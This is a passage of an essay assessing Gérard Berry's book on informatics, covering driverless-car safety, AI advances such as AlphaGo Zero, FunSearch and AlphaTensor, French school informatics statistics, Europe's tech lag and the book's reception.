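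His "very vague idea" is now partly out of date. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its answers. When the model writes a rhyming couplet, for example, they could often detect possible rhyme words inside the network before it began the second line. When they suppressed one of these words, the line usually ended differently. But their method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

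### Driverless cars

The publisher's description of Berry's book lists autonomous vehicles among the trends the book explains. In the debate after the April talk, an audience member doubted that AI would replace human intelligence in many fields, arguing that even the most average driver anticipates danger much better than a driverless car, thanks to imagination and emotion.

Berry said that people are rather unfit to drive, citing braking as an example. To stop efficiently, a car has to brake each wheel differently depending on the state of the ground. A driver would need four pedals to do this but has only two legs. Berry thought the real difficulty was mixing ordinary and driverless cars, a problem that would disappear once all cars were driverless and communicated with one another. He added that human error, not technical failure, had caused the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island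 and Chernobyl.

These arguments are not very good. Automatic brakes show that computers react quickly and control several things at once, but the question was about anticipation. The nuclear accidents had technical causes as well. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open while a lamp in the control room suggested that it had closed, and the Chernobyl reactor had serious design flaws.

On safety, though, the evidence since then mostly favours Berry. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, published *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* in 2025. They found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The figures are Waymo's own, but they cover 56.7 million miles.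 The cars drove those miles among human drivers, so mixed traffic was evidently less of an obstacle than Berry had expected.

However, an accident in San Francisco in October 2023 supports Berry's questioner. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Its software had misclassified the accident as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Most drivers would have realised that she might be under the car. This weakness would remain even if every car were driverless, because there would still be pedestrians.

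### Go, life and invention

In the same answer, Berry warned that it is very unwise to call something impossible. He recalled that linguists had once said this about machine translation but no longer did. In a famous case, the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that no program could reliably translate "The box was in the pen". A translator has to know that a toy box fits into a playpen (*parc* in French) but not into a writing pen (*stylo*). Anyone writing the rules by hand would need an endless supply of such facts. A learning program can learn to choose the right word from large numbers of sentences, without being given those facts explicitly.

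Berry's second example was AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind presented in October 2017, the month his book came out. The program started with only the rules of go and learned from its mistakes. After three days and almost five million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Berry said that a go player can lose and play again, which is not the case in life. This is his most perceptive remark about AI, because reinforcement learning depends on failure, and no car can learn from five million crashes on real roads. His account of simulation suggests a way around this. Simulated cars can crash as often as their developers like, and Waymo uses simulation heavily. But a simulation can easily leave out a rare scene, such as a pedestrian trapped under the car.

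Berry judged in 2019 that deep learning was still very far from true intelligence. He offered no test for this, but he said that people are good at inventing and often very mediocre the rest of the time. He also thought that computers sorely lacked humour, which might take them the longest to acquire.

His view of invention has not held up in mathematics. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described FunSearch, in which a language model writes many short programs, a second program scores the results, and the model then varies the best ones. They applied it to the cap set problem, which is to find the most points one can choose from a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. The largest known set in eight dimensions had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. Mathematics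 is more like go than life in that a failed attempt harms nobody and the program can try again.

AI has also invented algorithms, the subject closest to Berry's own work. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022), Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues turned the search for ways to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers, into a game. Their program, AlphaTensor, learned to play it using methods developed from AlphaGo Zero's. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications by the school method and 49 by one that the German mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaTensor found a previously unknown method that takes 47, though it works only in an arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0.

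## The book's message to France and its reception

The practical concern behind Berry's book is Europe's dependence on computing that others design or own. For example, Google DeepMind, which built AlphaTensor, is based in London but has belonged to Google since 2014. In the April 2019 talk, Berry said he had written the book to explain what informatics really is and why Europe had missed its chance with it from the start.

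### A tool or a science?

Berry criticizes the habit of treating informatics as a tool. In 1985 he sat on the teaching council of the École polytechnique, the leading French engineering school, where physicists and mathematicians were still asking whether informatics was a science. The school later decided that it was and should therefore be taught. But the phrase *outil informatique* ("computing tool") remained in use, and Berry thinks it did great damage. He sees informatics, like physics, as a generator of tools rather than a tool itself. He considers the idea that "it's enough to know how to use it" equally disastrous, and blames it for France's total dependence on the United States and Asia.

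Berry had been complaining for years that people had long confused informatics with its uses. That complaint is the title of his half of a double interview, Dowek and Berry's *L'informatique oblige à repenser la classification des sciences* (2010).

Berry's argument is more convincing about the people who make decisions than about the general public. Most people drive well without understanding engines, and Germany built a car industry without needing most of its people to be mechanics. But a minister who has only ever used software will find it hard to foresee what others could build with it.

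The publisher's description of the French edition of Berry's *The Hyperpower of Computer Science* (2017) says that Uber took many political leaders by surprise because France and Europe understand information technology so poorly. A taxi company used to need cars and a dispatcher. Once passengers and drivers both carried phones that could determine their location, a company could use an algorithm to match them without owning any cars.

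Berry made the same point about Booking.com in April 2019. He said the company understood that to dominate the hotel business it must not own any hotels, because a hotel is matter and matter means trouble. Knowing who wants to go where, all over the world, is more important, and hoteliers cannot know that themselves. The example applies mental inversion to business. Berry added that the winner tends to take everything, which he called a formidable problem. Travellers prefer the site with the most hotels and hotels need the site with the most travellers, so a latecomer has little to offer either group.

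Booking.com illustrates the idea well, but Uber is a doubtful example of ignorance. In January 2008, a year before Uber existed, a commission led by the economist Jacques Attali advised the French government to allow many more taxis. Drivers, many of whom had paid large sums for their licences, blocked roads in protest, and the government backed down. French politicians knew that passengers could not find taxis. A better grasp of algorithms might have helped them guess what kind of competitor would come, but they would still have had to choose between drivers and passengers.

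### From the 1983 report to the lycée of 2019

Berry's remedy begins with teaching informatics at school. In 1983 he and Maurice Nivat, a pioneer of theoretical computer science in France, gave the research minister, Laurent Fabius, a report on the urgent need to teach the subject. In 2013 he took part in a second report, for the Academy of Sciences, whose title translates as "Teaching informatics: it is urgent to wait no longer". Its content was much the same, and Berry concluded that nothing at all had happened in thirty years.

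That is an exaggeration. In 1985 the government, by then led by Fabius, launched a plan to put about 120,000 computers in schools. Lycées (upper secondary schools) offered an informatics option in the 1980s, which the ministry abolished in 1992, restored in 1995 and abolished again in 1998. From 2012, pupils in the final year of the science stream could choose a course called ISN, for two hours a week. Successive governments did a good deal but rarely kept it up, and their most expensive effort was supplying machines. This history arguably supports Berry's complaint about "tools" better than thirty years of inaction would.

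In 2015 the ministry added informatics to the primary and *collège* (lower secondary) curricula. Petit (2015), then president of the Société informatique de France (SIF), the learned society of French computer scientists, welcomed the decision but predicted that some would call the campaign a fight over jobs. He replied that children need an education for the world they live in, not for their parents' world. The suspicion is still reasonable because Berry also asks for more posts in his own field, so figures from outside the profession are more valuable.

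The largest change came in September 2019, when a reform of the lycée created two courses. All pupils in *seconde*, the first year, now take *Sciences numériques et technologie* (SNT). In *première*, the second year, pupils in the general stream choose three specialisms, which can include *Numérique et sciences informatiques* (NSI), and they keep two in *terminale*, the final year. In the outline of his last course, Berry (2019) wrote that informatics education was "finally" arriving in the lycée. In April, though, he called the name SNT obscure and uninviting, and said the education ministry seemed to regard the word *informatique* as an obscenity.

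### French teaching in 2025–2026

Few pupils choose NSI, and the number is falling quickly. According to the ministry's official statistics in *Les choix d'enseignements de spécialité et d'enseignements optionnels à la rentrée 2025* (Leduc and Miconnet, 2026), 4.0% of general-stream pupils in *terminale* took NSI in autumn 2025, down from 4.5% a year earlier. SIF's *NSI au lycée général* (2026) reports 15,055 pupils, down from 17,061 in 2024, and also gives the proportion who dropped each subject after *première*. The table combines these dropout rates with the shares from Leduc and Miconnet.

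| Specialism | Share of final-year pupils, 2024 | Share, 2025 | Girls among them, 2025 | Gave it up after *première* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 44.8% | 44.8% | 41.8% | about 33% |
| Physics and chemistry | 31.7% | 32.9% | 47.5% | under 30% |
| NSI | 4.5% | 4.0% | 15.5% | 59.2% |
| Engineering sciences | 1.5% | 1.4% | 14.2% | nearly 70% |

Every pupil has to drop one of three specialisms, so the average dropout rate is 33%. The rate for NSI is almost twice that. Girls make up 55.6% of the final year, but only 2,332 of them took NSI nationwide. SIF expects another fall in 2026 because the number taking NSI in *première* also dropped, by 2,102.

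In 2017, 23,013 final-year pupils took ISN, according to *La spécialité « Numérique et sciences informatiques »* (2024), an article in SIF's bulletin, *1024*. NSI now has about a third fewer final-year pupils.

Pupil numbers alone don't show how much more time each pupil now spends studying informatics. ISN took two hours a week for one year, whereas NSI takes four hours in *première* and six in *terminale*. SIF (2023) calculated that the reform had multiplied the hours per pupil by five and the total hours by almost seven. Even after the fall, the 2025 numbers (34,803 pupils in *première* and 15,055 in *terminale*) mean that French lycées teach about 230,000 pupil-hours of specialist informatics a week, five times the 46,000 taught in 2017, when Berry's book came out.

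The compulsory course, SNT, has been less successful. In a December 2024 report, inspectors from the Ministère de l'Éducation nationale concluded that it does not meet its aims, has no effect on what pupils go on to study, and is too often treated as a minor subject. According to a written question in the Assemblée nationale, the inspectors found that pupils, teachers and schools see little at stake in it.

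All this fits Berry's view that France does not take informatics seriously, but the table also contains evidence against his explanation. Engineering sciences, a subject about physical machines, does even worse than NSI. If habits of thought formed by dealing with matter were the main obstacle, engineering sciences should do better. The rules of the lycée probably explain more. A pupil who wants to study science at university can keep only two specialisms, and mathematics with physics is the safest pair. Also, 44% of lycées did not offer NSI in 2024.

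SIF's own analysis in 1024 (2025) combines both explanations. It blames competition between specialisms, but also authorities who see no link between NSI and the country's capacity in artificial intelligence. For the longer term, SIF proposes letting pupils keep three specialisms in *terminale*. More modestly, it suggests offering a three-hour informatics option and turning SNT into a real informatics course.

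### Other explanations of Europe's lag

Berry said in April 2019 that France was the world's second power in software research in 1983, though nobody elsewhere seemed to know it, and that it had since become invisible industrially. If he is right about 1983, France had enough people who understood the science, and the problem lay in turning their research into commercial products.

Europeans understood informatics well enough to build Booking.com, ARM and Esterel Technologies, but did not keep ownership of them. Geert-Jan Bruinsma founded Booking.com in the Netherlands in 1996, and the American company Priceline bought it in 2005 for $133 million. Berry praised the British chip designer ARM, which by then belonged to the Japanese group SoftBank, and mentioned that Esterel Technologies, his own former company, had become American.

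Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, emphasised money and markets in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. Young companies in Europe struggle to raise enough capital to grow and face different rules in each country. Nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of a billion dollars between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad. Draghi also listed a shortage of skills, so his account is compatible with Berry's.

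Several of Berry's own remarks also suggest that better teaching could simply train more engineers for California. He said that companies such as Apple need huge numbers of skilled engineers, whom few others can afford, and that even the Collège de France found it increasingly hard to attract mathematicians because of salaries abroad. Asked for today's equivalent of the French nuclear deterrent, he answered that France was already out of the game, and that the deterrent had been cheap by comparison.

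Berry could reply that investors and ministers with a better mental model would have seen what Booking.com was worth. That is plausible, but it supports educating a small number of decision-makers, and the lycée is a slow way to reach them. SIF estimates that a lycée reform takes at least eight years to affect employment. For the 2019 reform, that means 2027 at the earliest, so we cannot yet judge Berry's remedy by the state of French industry.

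### Reception

The earliest published response came from Canal Académie, the online magazine of the five academies of the Institut de France. In November 2017 its president, Pitte, wrote an editorial about the book, saying it offered the intellectual means to understand and master the spread of computing. He echoed Berry's warning against "the servile position of simple users" of what others design elsewhere. The magazine also interviewed Berry, but it was hardly neutral, since he belongs to the Academy of Sciences, one of the five academies.

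The École de Paris du management, which organises debates for managers and researchers, invited Berry to discuss the book's themes in April 2019. Besides the question about driverless cars, the audience asked how computer scientists could work with social scientists. Berry replied that each group needed to understand the other's reasoning, and gave the example of epidemiologists who could not compare cancer cases with patients' places of residence because privacy rules barred access to the data. In the published debate, nobody challenged his account of France's decline.

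Berry and Michael Fourman, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, translated the book for its 2021 English edition. In the preface, Berry warns that he wrote the book for a French audience and that some discussions may not interest readers elsewhere, although he thinks many European countries have been as slow as France. He also says he is not an expert on every topic he covers and asks readers to report mistakes.

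In its publicity, the publisher Odile Jacob calls Berry's book "very instructive" and presents it as the first to explain everything about information technology.

Searches found no independent reviews of the book in *1024*, on the computing blog Binaire, on the sites of Michel Volle and Laurent Bloch, who write about computing, or on the readers' site Babelio. An online shop's page for Berry's *Hyperpower of Informatics* has no reader reviews either. There is too little evidence to say what critics or ordinary readers thought of the book.
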